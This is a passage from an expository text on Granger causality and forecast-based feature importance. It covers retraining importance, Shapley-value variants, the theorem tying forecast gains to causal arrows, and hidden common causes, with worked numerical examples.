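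$$\mathrm{LOCO} = T_{X \to Y} = I(Y_t ; X_{<t} \mid Y_{<t}, Z_{<t}).$$

The quantity on the right is known more generally as the *conditional mutual information* between $Y_t$ and the past of X given the rest of the past. Over a whole recording, the total fall in log loss equals the sum of these terms across all time steps, which is called directed information. *Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) uses this identity.

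Under squared error, retraining importance is instead the difference between the two error variances in Granger's 1969 definition, which is 0.16 in the earlier example with variances of 1.16 and 1.00. Du and colleagues write this quantity, in the general notation, as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \,\middle|\, X_{-j}\right)\right],$$

which is the variation that remains in the best forecast once the other inputs are fixed. They show that conditional resampling has the same target if one halves the score. The factor of one half is necessary because the real value and its replacement each contribute one share of this variation to the error. An engineer with an optimal forecaster and an accurate sampler can therefore estimate retraining importance without retraining.

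Ewald and colleagues (Result 7.11) show that if the full and retrained models are both optimal, under squared error or log loss, a nonzero retraining importance implies that $Y$ depends on $X_j$ given the other inputs. A value of zero implies conditional independence only under log loss, because squared error misses a feature that changes only the variance of $Y$. In their example, $Y$ is normal with mean $X_2$ and variance $X_1$, so $X_1$ has zero importance under squared error.

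For example, suppose $X_1$ is 1 or 9 with equal probability, independently of $X_2$. With or without $X_1$, the best point forecast is $X_2$ and its expected squared error is 5, so retraining importance is zero. A forecaster that gives probabilities can do better with $X_1$, by issuing a narrow forecast when the variance is 1 and a wide one when it is 9. Its expected log loss is 1.97, compared with 2.15 for the best forecaster without $X_1$.

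Muhammad and colleagues note that in financial markets, fluctuations in one asset's returns can help to predict how volatile another asset will be, even if they do not help to predict its average return. To measure how much the choice of loss function matters, they trained two versions of a neural forecaster on simulated series in which every link acted only through the variance. One version minimised squared error and the other a log loss that assumes a normal distribution. They then scored how often a true link ranked above an absent one, so guessing would score about 0.5. The squared-error version scored 0.521 and the log-loss version 1.000. However, the normal log loss responds only to changes in the mean and the variance, and not to a change in, say, the skewness of the outcomes.

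A nonzero score from conditional resampling implies that $X_j$ and $Y$ are dependent given the other inputs, even if the forecaster is poor. If they were independent given the other inputs, replacing $X_j$ with a fresh draw from $p(X_j \mid X_{-j})$ would leave the joint distribution of inputs and target unchanged, so the expected loss of any forecaster would stay the same. Retraining importance supports the same conclusion only if the models are optimal.

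### Why all lags must go together

Granger non-causality concerns the whole past of a series, which a forecaster usually receives as several inputs, one for each lag. Scoring the lags one at a time raises the same problem as the exact copy, because neighbouring values of a slowly changing series are nearly the same.

Suppose that $Y_t = X_{t-1} + N_t$ and $X_t = 0.95\,X_{t-1}$ plus noise, where $N$ is white noise and both $X$ and $N$ have variance 1. An optimal forecaster of $Y$ that uses the past of both series has an expected squared error of 1. Removing $X_{t-1}$ but keeping all earlier lags raises the error only to 1.10, because $X_{t-2}$ is a good substitute for $X_{t-1}$. Removing only $X_{t-2}$ does not raise it at all. Removing all of $X$'s past raises it to 1.31, and the rise would be larger if $Y$'s past did not also contain information about $X$. The single-lag scores of 0.10 and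 zero therefore understate the 0.31 improvement that $X$'s past as a whole provides.

If a series repeats exactly every week, as a timetable can, and the forecaster receives two weeks of daily lags, every lag has a copy. Each lag would therefore score zero when removed alone, however much the series as a whole improves the forecast. Removing the lags as one group avoids this problem. Zheng and Raskutti define retraining importance for groups of features, and Blesch and colleagues advise dropping related features together.

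### What averaging over subsets does to the comparison

Refitted Shapley values also compare forecasts with and without a feature, but they average the comparison over many baselines. With two candidate series, $X$ and $Z$, and the past of $Y$ in every model, the Shapley value of $X$ is the average of its gains in the pairwise and full tests.

This gives credit to features that add nothing once the others are present. At the crossing, the light and the quick walker's decision together lower the expected log loss for the slow walker from 0.69 to 0.33. The quick walker's decision is credited with 0.11 of this gain and the light with 0.26, although the decision adds nothing to a forecast that already includes the light.

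*MinShap* (2026) makes the same point with a chain, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$. If $X_1$ and the noise added at each step have variance 1, and the loss is squared error, the Shapley values of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, and their retraining importances are 0, 0 and 1. Unlike the quick walker, $X_1$ does influence the target, through $X_2$ and $X_3$. A feature with a positive Shapley value and zero retraining importance may therefore be an indirect cause or have no causal influence.

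### Marginal or conditional replacement

Shapley values are most common as explanations of single predictions, in which $v(S)$ is not a loss but the forecaster's average output when it has only the features in $S$. Since a trained forecaster needs a value for every input, one must average over the features outside $S$, written $X_{\bar S}$. The two candidates are

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] \quad \text{(marginal)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\right] \quad \text{(conditional)}.$$

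In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known method of this kind. Their theory used the conditional average, but they approximated it with the marginal average, which is much easier to compute.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal average, which had been used as an approximation, is the right quantity, and that the conditional average it approximated is the wrong one. They distinguish a real-world feature from the number entered into the program. The inputs cause the program's output, however the real features are causally related. Explaining the output therefore means intervening on some inputs while the rest keep their usual joint distribution, which gives the marginal average. Conditioning on the fixed inputs would instead use the information they carry about the others.

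One example is a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with two yes-or-no inputs that always agree. Its average output is 0.5, and its output at (1, 1) is 1. The conditional method divides this difference of 0.5 equally, giving 0.25 to each input even though the model ignores $x_2$. The marginal method gives all 0.5 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$.

Janzing and colleagues also report experiments on linear models, in which marginal Shapley values came closer than conditional values to the true contributions. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly what the marginal Shapley value equals for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how far conditional values depart from this definition, but not that the definition is right.

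The case for the conditional average is that the marginal method uses unrealistic inputs. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) simulated points with 20 features that normally agree with one another, except in rare outliers, where the first five disagree with the rest. Their detector found every outlier. Marginal Shapley values failed to give those five features the top five scores in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional values had a much lower error rate.

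The same researchers showed that marginal scores can be misleading about what a model does. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases, presumably by reconstructing information about sex from other inputs. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but its conditional scores were similar to the original's.

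These arguments depend on whether two models that agree on all realistic inputs but differ on unrealistic ones should get the same explanation. Conditional scores are the same for both models, which Frye and colleagues consider a merit. They prove that, as a model approaches the optimum, its conditional scores come to describe how the features predict the target in the data. They also trained a separate forecaster on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features, and the resulting Shapley values agreed with the conditional scores of a single fixed model. Conditional scores thus measure something close to information, but they cannot distinguish the forecasters $X$ and $X'$ in the example of the exact copy. Someone who fears that the sensor behind $X$ may fail needs to know which forecaster is in use.

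Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model of default risk on a large loan dataset, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the top-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features by marginal values, because conditional values give credit to features that the model does not use.

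One study combined real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Its sparse linear model tended to pick one gene from each correlated group, sometimes the wrong one. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. A different linear model, which spreads weight over correlated inputs, did about as well with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while computing the conditional values took six hours. Neither result makes Shapley values a test of causal influence. A correlated gene was a good clue to a cause in this simulation because every association between a gene and the response ran through the 40 causal genes. It might not be if an unmeasured factor affected both gene activity and drug response.

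Blöbaum and Minorics, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later conceded part of the objection. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) keep the intervention on the inputs but average only over combinations in a realistic region, so that the model's behaviour elsewhere cannot distort the scores. They still reject the conditional average, because it can give similar scores to two correlated features when the model depends on only one.

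Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, warns that marginal ones mislead when features are strongly dependent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one. The two versions agree only if the features are independent, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks researchers always to name the version they computed.

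The marginal version is often called "interventional", a name that is easy to misread because the intervention is on the program's input, not on the world. In a forecaster that lacks the light, switching the input for the quick walker from "waits" to "walks" raises the forecast for the slow one. The quick walker therefore gets a high interventional score, even though pushing the quick walker into the road would not affect the slow one.

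*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines another version that accounts for causal relations among the real features. It replaces the marginal average with an average over the distribution that would follow an intervention in the world. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends this causal average for explaining causal processes, the marginal average for explaining a model, and the conditional average for explaining a system in which some combinations of features are impossible. To compute the causal version, however, an analyst must already know at least part of the causal order of the features, so its scores cannot be evidence for the causal relations the analyst assumed.

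## The theorem that links forecast gain to causal influence

In a time series, the order of the observations in time reveals much of the causal order, which an analyst of other data has to know beforehand. With a few further assumptions, we can draw conclusions about the causal graph from a forecast gain. The best-known textbook version of this result is Theorem 10.3 of Peters and colleagues, titled "Justification of Granger causality".

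### The statement

Suppose a structural causal model with independent noise terms generates all the recorded series. It has no instantaneous effects, so every arrow in the full time graph runs from an earlier step to a later one. The data are also faithful to that graph. Pick two of the series, X and Y, and let Z stand for all the others. Then the summary graph has an arrow from X to Y if and only if, at some time $t$,

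$$Y_t \not\perp X_{<t} \mid (Y_{<t},\, Z_{<t}).$$

This dependence is Granger causality in the general sense, so the arrow exists exactly when the past of X lowers an optimal forecaster's log loss. In principle, testing each ordered pair of series once therefore recovers the whole summary graph.

The theorem relies heavily on time order. Peters and colleagues point out that, for variables without a time order, any distribution satisfies the Markov condition for a graph that joins every pair of variables, whatever order the arrows follow. In that setting, an analyst cannot tell from a dependence alone which way an arrow points.

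### Why a gain implies an arrow

The easiest way to prove this half is to suppose that there is no arrow from X to Y and show that the past of X then does not improve the forecast of Y. Every path in the full time graph between $Y_t$ and a past value of X has an arrow at the $Y_t$ end that points either into $Y_t$ or out of it.

- If the arrow points into $Y_t$, the next variable on the path is a direct cause of $Y_t$. It lies in the past and does not belong to X, so the forecaster already knows it. Since one of its arrows points away from it, it is the middle of a chain or a fork, and knowing it blocks the path.
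- If the arrow points out of $Y_t$, the path heads into the future and has to turn round to reach the past of X. Where it turns, two arrows meet head to head. This collider and everything downstream of it come later than $t$, so the forecaster knows none of them, and the path is blocked there too.

The past of Y and Z therefore d-separates $Y_t$ from the past of X, so by the causal Markov condition, $Y_t$ is independent of the past of X given the past of Y and Z. This argument does not require faithfulness.

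In the file of walkers, where A influences B and B influences C, the path $A_{t-2} \to B_{t-1} \to C_t$ is blocked at $B_{t-1}$, and the path $A_{t-1} \to B_t \to C_{t+1} \leftarrow C_t$ is blocked at the collider $C_{t+1}$. A collider blocks a path only while it is unknown, so the second path opens if $C_{t+1}$ leaks into the inputs, for instance through a filter that smooths each value with later ones. With this leak, the best forecast of $C_t$ from the past of B and C has an error variance of 21.0, and adding the past of A reduces it to 20.8. The forecast does improve, even though there is no arrow from A to C. Selecting recordings based on what happened later in them can create the same kind of dependence.

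A second proof doesn't use paths and shows where the Markov condition comes from. If X is not a direct cause of Y, the assignment for $Y_t$ contains only the noise term $N^Y_t$ and past values of Y and Z. Given those past values, only the noise is uncertain. The past of X was built from earlier noise terms, all independent of $N^Y_t$, so knowing it cannot reduce that uncertainty.

The Markov condition therefore follows from the independence of the noise terms. Peters and colleagues derive it from the structural causal model, whereas many introductions to causal inference postulate it. Doubting the condition for a given recording means doubting that the noise terms are independent, usually because a cause outside the model may act on more than one variable inside it. An unrecorded traffic light, for example, would enter the noise of both strangers at the crossing.

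The derivation covers only graphs with finitely many variables, but the full time graph is infinite. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this difference but set it aside. Mathematicians have since closed the gap for linear models. Earlier work had proved the Markov condition for vector autoregressions, the many-series version of the regressions in Granger's test, when they have no instantaneous effects. *Causality for VARMA processes with instantaneous effects* (González-Pérez, 2025) extended the proof to models with instantaneous effects and to models in which past noise terms also enter directly. It also gives conditions under which faithfulness holds with probability one.

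### What the converse needs

Now suppose there is an arrow from X to Y. Conditioning on other variables cannot d-separate two variables joined by an arrow. Without d-separation, the Markov condition still allows the variables to be independent, but faithfulness rules this out, which completes the proof of Theorem 10.3.

This example shows why some such assumption is necessary. Let $X_{t-1}$ be a yes-or-no variable. $Y_t$ copies $X_{t-1}$ if a fair coin lands heads and takes the opposite value if it lands tails. X appears in the assignment for Y, but $Y_t$ is "yes" half the time whatever the value of $X_{t-1}$, so the past of X gives no forecast gain.

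Faithfulness is more than the converse requires. Theorem 10.4 of Peters and colleagues treats two series without it, and has two parts:

1. If Y depends on the past of X given its own past, at any time, the summary graph has an arrow from X to Y.
2. If there is no such dependence at any time, the summary graph has no arrow from X to Y, provided that there are no instantaneous effects and that every finite set of variables has a strictly positive joint density. The proof also uses causal minimality.

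With only two series, Part 1 holds even if there are instantaneous effects. If X does not act on Y, all the direct causes of $Y_t$ lie in Y's own past, which is among the forecaster's inputs. With a third series Z this can fail, because X may act on $Z_t$ and $Z_t$ on $Y_t$ within the same step, and a forecaster that uses only past values does not have $Z_t$ as an input. The forecast gain then reflects a real but indirect influence.

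An analyst who already knows that influence between two series runs in only one direction can use part 1 to identify that direction. If the past of X improves the forecast of Y, the influence runs from X to Y. This inference requires only the Markov condition.

The proof of part 2 assumes an arrow from some past value $X_s$ to $Y_t$ and no forecast gain, then derives a contradiction. If $Y_t$ is independent of the entire past of X given its own past, it is also independent of $X_s$ given its own past and the other values of X that directly cause it. But under causal minimality, deleting the arrow from $X_s$ must break the Markov condition, so $Y_t$ must depend on $X_s$ given its other direct causes.

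These two statements do not yet contradict each other, because the independence is conditional on all of Y's past, while the dependence is conditional on only the direct causes. A contradiction follows if the density is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values is possible, so no variable is an exact function of others. Then conditioning on further variables that $Y_t$ does not affect cannot remove its dependence on a direct cause.

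Otherwise, Y can be independent of X given $X'$ even if X is the real cause, as with the exact copy in the previous section. If $X'$ could differ from X even slightly, with every combination of values possible, X would carry some information that $X'$ lacks.

The argument also works with more than two series. We can add the past of Z to the known variables because, without instantaneous effects, $Y_t$ cannot affect any of it. This agrees with a more general remark by Peters and colleagues that the Markov condition and minimality are enough to find the graph once the causal order is known and there are no hidden variables.

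Minimality, the weaker assumption, is also easier to accept. Peters and colleagues suggest treating it as a convention against redundant descriptions. If an arrow violates minimality and all densities are strictly positive, deleting the arrow changes no prediction about interventions. In the coin example, forcing X to "yes" leaves Y at 50%, so an analyst who misses the arrow will still predict every intervention correctly. The arrow matters only for asking what a particular Y would have been had X been different. Two routes of influence that cancel exactly violate faithfulness but not minimality, so a full test can still find the arrows.

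### What an arrow means

An arrow from X to Y in the summary graph means that X influences Y, at one or more lags, by a route that does not pass through any other series in the model. The graph does not show the lag, sign or size of this influence.

We can express the same idea as an experiment in which we set one past value of X by hand, hold the rest of the recorded past fixed, and see whether the probabilities for $Y_t$ change. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) proves that X has a direct effect in this sense if and only if X Granger-causes Y. The proof assumes that Y is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. Its key step is that, once the rest of the past is fixed, setting X and observing it give the same probabilities for Y. Observing X still gives information about its own causes, but here those causes give no further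 information about Y.

A link is "direct" only relative to the series included in the analysis. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, uses a chain of five series in which each drives the next. If the third is unrecorded, a Granger test finds a direct link from the second to the fourth. Intervening on the second does change the fourth, so the influence is real, and the only mistake would be to conclude that nothing lies between them. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) classes this case as "not a failure". Likewise, in the file of walkers, an analyst who had not recorded B would find an arrow from A to C, which would be correct for that recording.

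In Elvira's other example, an unmeasured variable, breathing, drives both heart rate and blood pressure. A Granger test can then link heart rate to blood pressure even though, in the example, changing one would not change the other. A positive test looks the same in both examples, so the analyst needs outside knowledge to tell whether the omitted variable is a go-between or a common cause.

A missing arrow doesn't rule out influence either. A has no arrow to C but affects it through B. To find everything that X may influence, one has to follow the arrows from X through the other series.

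### The same link stated in terms of interventions

In *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems* (2010), the economists White and Lu proved an equivalence that resembles Theorem 10.3. In their framework, Y is a function of recorded and unobserved variables, and X directly causes Y if changing X while holding the other inputs fixed can change Y. Some writers had argued that Granger's notion of causality and Judea Pearl's belong to different categories. *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) relates both to direct causality and concludes that they are closely connected.

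White and Lu require *conditional exogeneity* instead of independent noise terms. Roughly, this means that once the recorded past of the other series is known, the past of X gives no information about the unobserved drivers of Y. Under this condition, Granger causality holds if and only if a corresponding form of structural causality holds. That form has to be restricted because in cases like the coin, X enters the function but can't be detected in the data. An equivalence must either exclude such an input or count it as no cause.

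Conditional exogeneity concerns one candidate cause and one outcome, so an economist may be able to defend it for interest rates and spending without modelling the rest of the economy. White and Pettenuzzo (2014), in *Granger causality, exogeneity, cointegration, and economic policy analysis*, used the same result to build a framework for policy analysis, with one group of variables as targets and another as controls.

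Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, define a causal effect through an intervention that sets X to a chosen value at one time $t$. The effect is the difference between the expected value of Y at a later time under this intervention and Y's usual average. They make two assumptions about the intervention. First, it must be unrelated to everything before $t$ and to the other series at $t$, which excludes instantaneous effects. Second, once all values up to and including $t$ are known, the future must unfold as it would have if the same values had arisen naturally. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2023) groups their work with other approaches that require "structural stability", meaning that an intervention on one part of a system leaves the workings of the other parts unchanged.

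Eichler and Didelez then draw a graph from full Granger tests, omitting the arrow from X to Y if the past of X does not help to forecast the next value of Y. A missing arrow implies that setting $X_t$ has no effect on $Y_{t+1}$. If no chain of arrows leads from X to Y, setting $X_t$ has no effect on Y at any later time. The one-step result holds because the best forecast of $Y_{t+1}$ from the whole past does not depend on X, and setting $X_t$ changes nothing that the forecast depends on.

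Here "no gain" implies "no effect" without faithfulness, because Eichler and Didelez define an effect as a change in expected values or probabilities, whereas Theorem 10.3 concerns an arrow in an assumed model. The coin example is therefore not a problem. They call the remaining arrows only "potentially causal". Calling them causal requires an intervention that somebody could carry out and a set of series rich enough for both assumptions to hold.

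If the data are jointly normal and the recorded series suffice to identify the effect, setting X to $x^*$ changes the expected value of Y $h$ steps later by $x^*$ times the regression coefficient of the latest value of X in the best $h$-step forecast. In the file of walkers, the coefficient of A's latest heading in the forecast of C's heading is 0 at one second and 0.25 at two seconds. Turning A by 10 degrees for one second therefore changes C's expected heading by zero one second later and by 2.5 degrees two seconds later.

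The most surprising of their examples contains a hidden common cause. With numbers chosen for illustration, and renamed series, it is

$$R_t := 0.5\,M_{t-1} + H_{t-2} + N^R_t$$
$$M_t := 0.5\,S_{t-1} + H_{t-1} + N^M_t$$
$$S_t := 0.5\,M_{t-1} + N^S_t$$

where $H$ is white noise that nobody records, with the same variance as the other noise terms. S acts on R only through M. But the best forecast of $R_t$ from the recorded series is $M_{t-1} - 0.25\,S_{t-2}$, so a full test finds a false arrow from S to R. It also doubles the apparent effect of M on R, from 0.5 to 1. Yet the two errors cancel in the two-step forecast of R, where the coefficient of S is $1 \times 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. That is exactly the true effect of setting S, $0.5 \times 0.5$.

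An analysis can therefore get an arrow wrong and still correctly predict what an intervention would do. Eichler and Didelez give a graphical rule, a time-series version of Pearl's *back-door criterion*, for checking which effects can be identified from the recorded series. By this rule, the calculation is justified for S and R but not for M and R, because H influences both M and R. The check requires a graph that includes H, so the analyst must at least suspect where this hidden series acts.

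### From distributions to trained forecasters

All these results concern probability distributions. An engineer has two trained forecasters, $f$ with the past of X in its input and $g$ without it. The expected log loss of any forecaster is the lowest possible loss for its inputs plus an excess, $\varepsilon$, which is zero only for an optimal forecaster. The expected difference between the two losses is therefore

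$$\text{measured gain} = T_{X \to Y} + \varepsilon_g - \varepsilon_f .$$

This difference equals the transfer entropy only under the *optimal-prediction condition*, which requires both excesses to be zero, or at least equal. If $g$ makes poor use of Y's past, the measured gain can be positive even when the transfer entropy is zero. If $f$ makes poor use of X, the measured gain can be zero or negative even when X influences Y. In the earlier example with a transfer entropy of 0.074 nats, excesses of 0.09 for $f$ and 0.01 for $g$ would produce a measured gain of −0.006.

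The choice of loss function also matters, because squared error does not detect a series that affects only the variance of Y. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) calls this Granger causality in variance without Granger causality in mean. Either kind alone implies Granger causality in the general sense.

The remaining conditions, which Elvira lists, are a correct number of lags and measurements without noise, averaging over time or gaps between samples. Elvira notes that real data often violate such assumptions. For instance, if the baseline includes too few lags of Z, the past of X can substitute for the missing lags and produce a false link. The table shows the errors that can occur when each condition fails. Here, a "false link" includes a real but indirect influence that appears direct in the test.

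| Condition | Example of a failure | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise terms, hence the Markov condition | an unrecorded series drives both X and Y | usually a false link; a missed one if the hidden influence offsets that of X |
| Faithfulness, or minimality with a strictly positive density | one series exactly duplicates another | missed link |
| No instantaneous effects | X acts on Y, or on a go-between, within one sampling interval | both |
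| Past of every other series in the baseline | a pairwise test on a chain of three series | usually a false link; a missed one if two routes cancel |
| No information from time $t$ or later | smoothing with future values | false link |
| Enough lags | X acts at a longer delay than the model covers | both |
| Accurate measurement at every step | noisy sensors or slow sampling | both |
| Optimal prediction | a badly trained baseline or full forecaster | both |
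| A loss that registers any change in the distribution | squared error when X affects only the variance | missed link |

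## Hidden common causes

The theorem in the previous section requires independent noise terms, and an unrecorded series that drives two recorded ones breaks this requirement. Causal sufficiency, the assumption that no such series exists, is hard to defend for most recordings, because few analysts can list everything that acts on the quantities they measure. When the assumption fails, the order in which the hidden series affects X and Y matters most. If it affects X first, X gives early information about Y.

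### A predictor with no influence

Let Z be a series that nobody records, and let it reach X after one step and Y after two:

$$X_t := Z_{t-1} + N^X_t, \qquad Y_t := Z_{t-2} + N^Y_t$$

Z and both noise terms are white noise with variance 1. Y's own past does not help forecast Y, since each value of Y contains a different, independent value of Z. The best forecast from Y's past is therefore always 0, with an error variance of 2.0. But the latest value of X, $X_{t-1} = Z_{t-2} + N^X_{t-1}$, contains the value of Z that will appear next in Y. Half the variance of $X_{t-1}$ comes from Z, so the best estimate of $Z_{t-2}$ is $0.5\,X_{t-1}$, with an error variance of 0.5. Adding the variance of Y's own noise gives an error variance of 1.5 for the forecast of Y.

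This is a strong result by the usual standards. With 200 time steps the F statistic would be about 66, and if the noise is normal the transfer entropy is 0.144 nats, nearly twice the 0.074 in the earlier example, where the influence was real. Yet X does not appear in the assignment for Y. If someone sets $X_{t-1}$ to 4, the forecaster predicts 2 for $Y_t$, but the expected value of $Y_t$ is still 0. If an experimenter keeps replacing X with random values of the same variance, the forecaster's error variance rises to 2.5, which is worse than if it ignored X.

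The fork $X_{t-1} \leftarrow Z_{t-2} \to Y_t$ is an open path because Z is not recorded. Recording Z and giving its past to the forecaster would close the path, and the error variance would then be 1.0 with or without X.

### When the false link runs both ways

The past of Y does not help forecast X here, because $X_t$ depends on $Z_{t-1}$, which does not reach Y until step $t+1$. A Granger test therefore finds a link from X to Y and none from Y to X. The asymmetry arises only because Z reaches X one step before it reaches Y, though it looks like a clear causal direction.

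This changes if Z has memory. Suppose that $Z_t$ is $0.8\,Z_{t-1}$ plus noise with variance 0.36, which keeps the variance of Z at 1.

| Hidden series | Target | Error variance from the target's own past | Error variance from both pasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| white noise | Y | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| white noise | X | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| autocorrelated | Y | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| autocorrelated | X | 1.60 | 1.58 |

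$Z_{t-1}$, which drives $X_t$, now resembles $Z_{t-3}$. X's past contains a noisy reading of $Z_{t-3}$, and $Y_{t-1}$ is another reading with independent noise, so using both gives a better estimate of $Z_{t-3}$. The false link from Y to X is weak and could easily go undetected in a short recording. If Z reached X and Y with the same delay, the two false links would be equally strong, and adding the other series' past would lower each error variance from 1.60 to 1.52.

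*Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models* (2012) describes a simulation of nearly this system, in which X and Y also have memory. In 100 recordings of 1,000 steps for each setting, linear Granger tests wrongly found a link from X to Y regardless of how strong Z's memory was. When Z's memory was strong, they also found a link from Y to X.

In a real recording from the same work, a sensor measured indoor and outdoor temperature every five minutes, 16,382 times, and Granger tests found influence in both directions. Outdoor temperature may well affect indoor temperature, but the reverse is hard to believe. Time of day may explain the result, since it affects both outdoor weather and people's use of heating.

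The other recording was 522 weekly prices of butter and cheddar cheese, about ten years of data. The two prices are strongly correlated, and a Granger test indicated that butter prices influence cheese prices. The more likely cause is the price of milk, which the data did not include. Cheese is stored and matured for longer than butter, so a change in the milk price should reach butter first, just as Z reaches X first. This explanation is an informed guess, but it accounts for both the link and its apparent direction.

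### When people act on what they expect

Anticipation is a case of a hidden common cause. In Maziarz's example, companies stock up before prices rise because they have information that leads them to expect the rise, and the same information also predicts it.

Monetary policy provides a well-documented example. Central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation, and standard economic theory holds that higher rates reduce inflation. Yet in statistical models of the economy, higher rates are often followed by higher inflation, a result economists call the price puzzle. *Anticipatory Monetary Policy and the 'Price Puzzle'* (2017), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that a one-point rise in the bank's policy rate is associated with inflation 0.18 percentage points higher in the next quarter, with a standard error of 0.064. The paper cites a survey of 70 studies from 31 countries,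 half of which showed the same puzzle.

In the example with Z, the sign of the estimated effect can also be wrong. Suppose that X reduces Y, so that the assignment for $Y_t$ gains the term $-0.2\,X_{t-1}$. The regression coefficient on $X_{t-1}$ adds this effect to the 0.5 that comes from Z, giving $+0.3$. If the true effect were $-0.5$, the two would cancel and X would appear to have no effect.

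Share prices and dividends are another example. Investors pay more for a share when they expect higher dividends, so the price rises before the dividends do. In *Valuation Ratios As Stock Market Predictors*, Shirvani and Wilbratte ran Granger tests on quarterly US data for 1901–1999. The ratio of price to earnings helped to predict earnings growth over the next five years, and the dividend yield (dividends divided by price) helped to predict dividend growth, both at the 1% significance level. Neither ratio significantly predicted share prices. These results don't show that bidding up a share makes the company more profitable, because investors' expectations could produce the same pattern.

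The evidence is weaker than those significance levels suggest. Five-year growth figures for successive quarters share 19 of their 20 quarters, so the 329 observations contain far less information than 329 independent ones would. Shirvani and Wilbratte also did not test whether dividends help to predict prices. *Cointegration and Tests of Present Value Models* (Campbell and Shiller, 1986) examined the theory that the gap between price and dividends is the market's best forecast of later dividend changes. A similar theory about long-term and short-term interest rates fitted postwar US data well, but the results for shares from 1871 to 1986 were "less encouraging" and depended on the assumed discount rate. In later work, Campbell and Shiller found that valuation ratios do predict share prices.

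### Adding more series

If a missing series causes the problem, the natural remedy is to record it. In the example, recording Z itself removes X's false gain completely, but a recording of Z with noise of variance 1 only reduces the gain from 0.5 to 0.17.

Economists have tried this remedy on the price puzzle. Many models include commodity prices, because increases in them tend to raise both inflation and interest rates. About half the estimates in the survey included them, and half of those still showed the puzzle. Another approach uses the central bank's own forecasts, which should summarise everything the bank knew. Analysts remove the part of each interest-rate change that the forecasts explain, then measure what follows the remainder. This eliminated the puzzle in American and British data, but not in Australian data, so anticipation remains the usual but unconfirmed explanation of the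 puzzle in Australia.

Adding series to the baseline can also hide true links. In the earlier example with a real influence, $Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + 0.4\,X_{t-1} + N_t$, the F statistic for 200 steps was 31.5. Suppose that another series, V, drives X with a delay of one step, accounts for 90% of its variance, and affects Y only through X. Once the baseline includes V's past, only the remaining 10% of X's variance can show an effect, and F falls to about 3.1, below the 5% threshold of 3.9. A long enough recording would still reveal the link. Adding a series that drives Y has the opposite effect, and one that accounted for half the variance of $N_t$ would raise F to about 63. Mastakouri, Schölkopf and Janzing (2020), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series*, apply this principle by conditioning on series that feed the target and avoiding those that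 feed the candidate cause.

A badly chosen series can create a false link. Suppose that X and a hidden series H both drive a recorded series W, and that H also drives Y:

$$W_t := X_{t-1} + H_{t-1} + N^W_t, \qquad Y_t := H_{t-2} + N^Y_t$$

X, H and the noise terms are white noise with variance 1. X has no influence on Y, and the pairwise test correctly shows no forecast gain, since the error variance is 2.00 with or without X. The full test, which includes W in the baseline, wrongly indicates influence because adding X reduces the error variance from 1.67 to 1.50. This happens because W is a collider, meaning that X and H both influence it. A forecaster that has both W and X can subtract X's contribution from W and so estimate H more accurately.

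W improves the forecast of Y, so an engineer who chose inputs for accuracy would keep it and could find a false link. The proof in the previous section rules this out when no hidden series acts on the recorded ones and the analyst conditions on their whole past. With hidden causes, the analyst needs some idea of the causal graph to choose the baseline, because neither including every recorded series nor picking the most accurate forecast is a safe way to choose it.

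### Methods that tolerate hidden causes

If all the noise in the first example is normal, no method can tell from X and Y alone that X doesn't influence Y. X and Y would have the same joint distribution if X were normal white noise with variance 2 and $Y_t$ were $0.5\,X_{t-1}$ plus independent normal noise with variance 1.5. In that case, X does influence Y. A method that allows for hidden causes must therefore use other information, such as non-normal noise, X's dependence on its own past, or additional series.

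TiMINo causality, a method from the 2012 work on butter and cheese, fits a model in which each series is a function of its causes plus independent noise, then tests whether the leftover errors are independent of the other series. If no model passes, it returns "I do not know". In the Z example, the error left after fitting X is uncorrelated with X but independent of it only if the noise is normal, so other noise can expose the false link. TiMINo gave no verdict in the simulations with a hidden cause or on the butter and cheese prices. With normal noise and a hidden series without memory, it failed like the other methods. In another simulation with one series hidden, a version that searches for partial structures recovered the correct partial graph in 82% of cases and gave a wrong one in 18%, while Granger tests were wrong every time.

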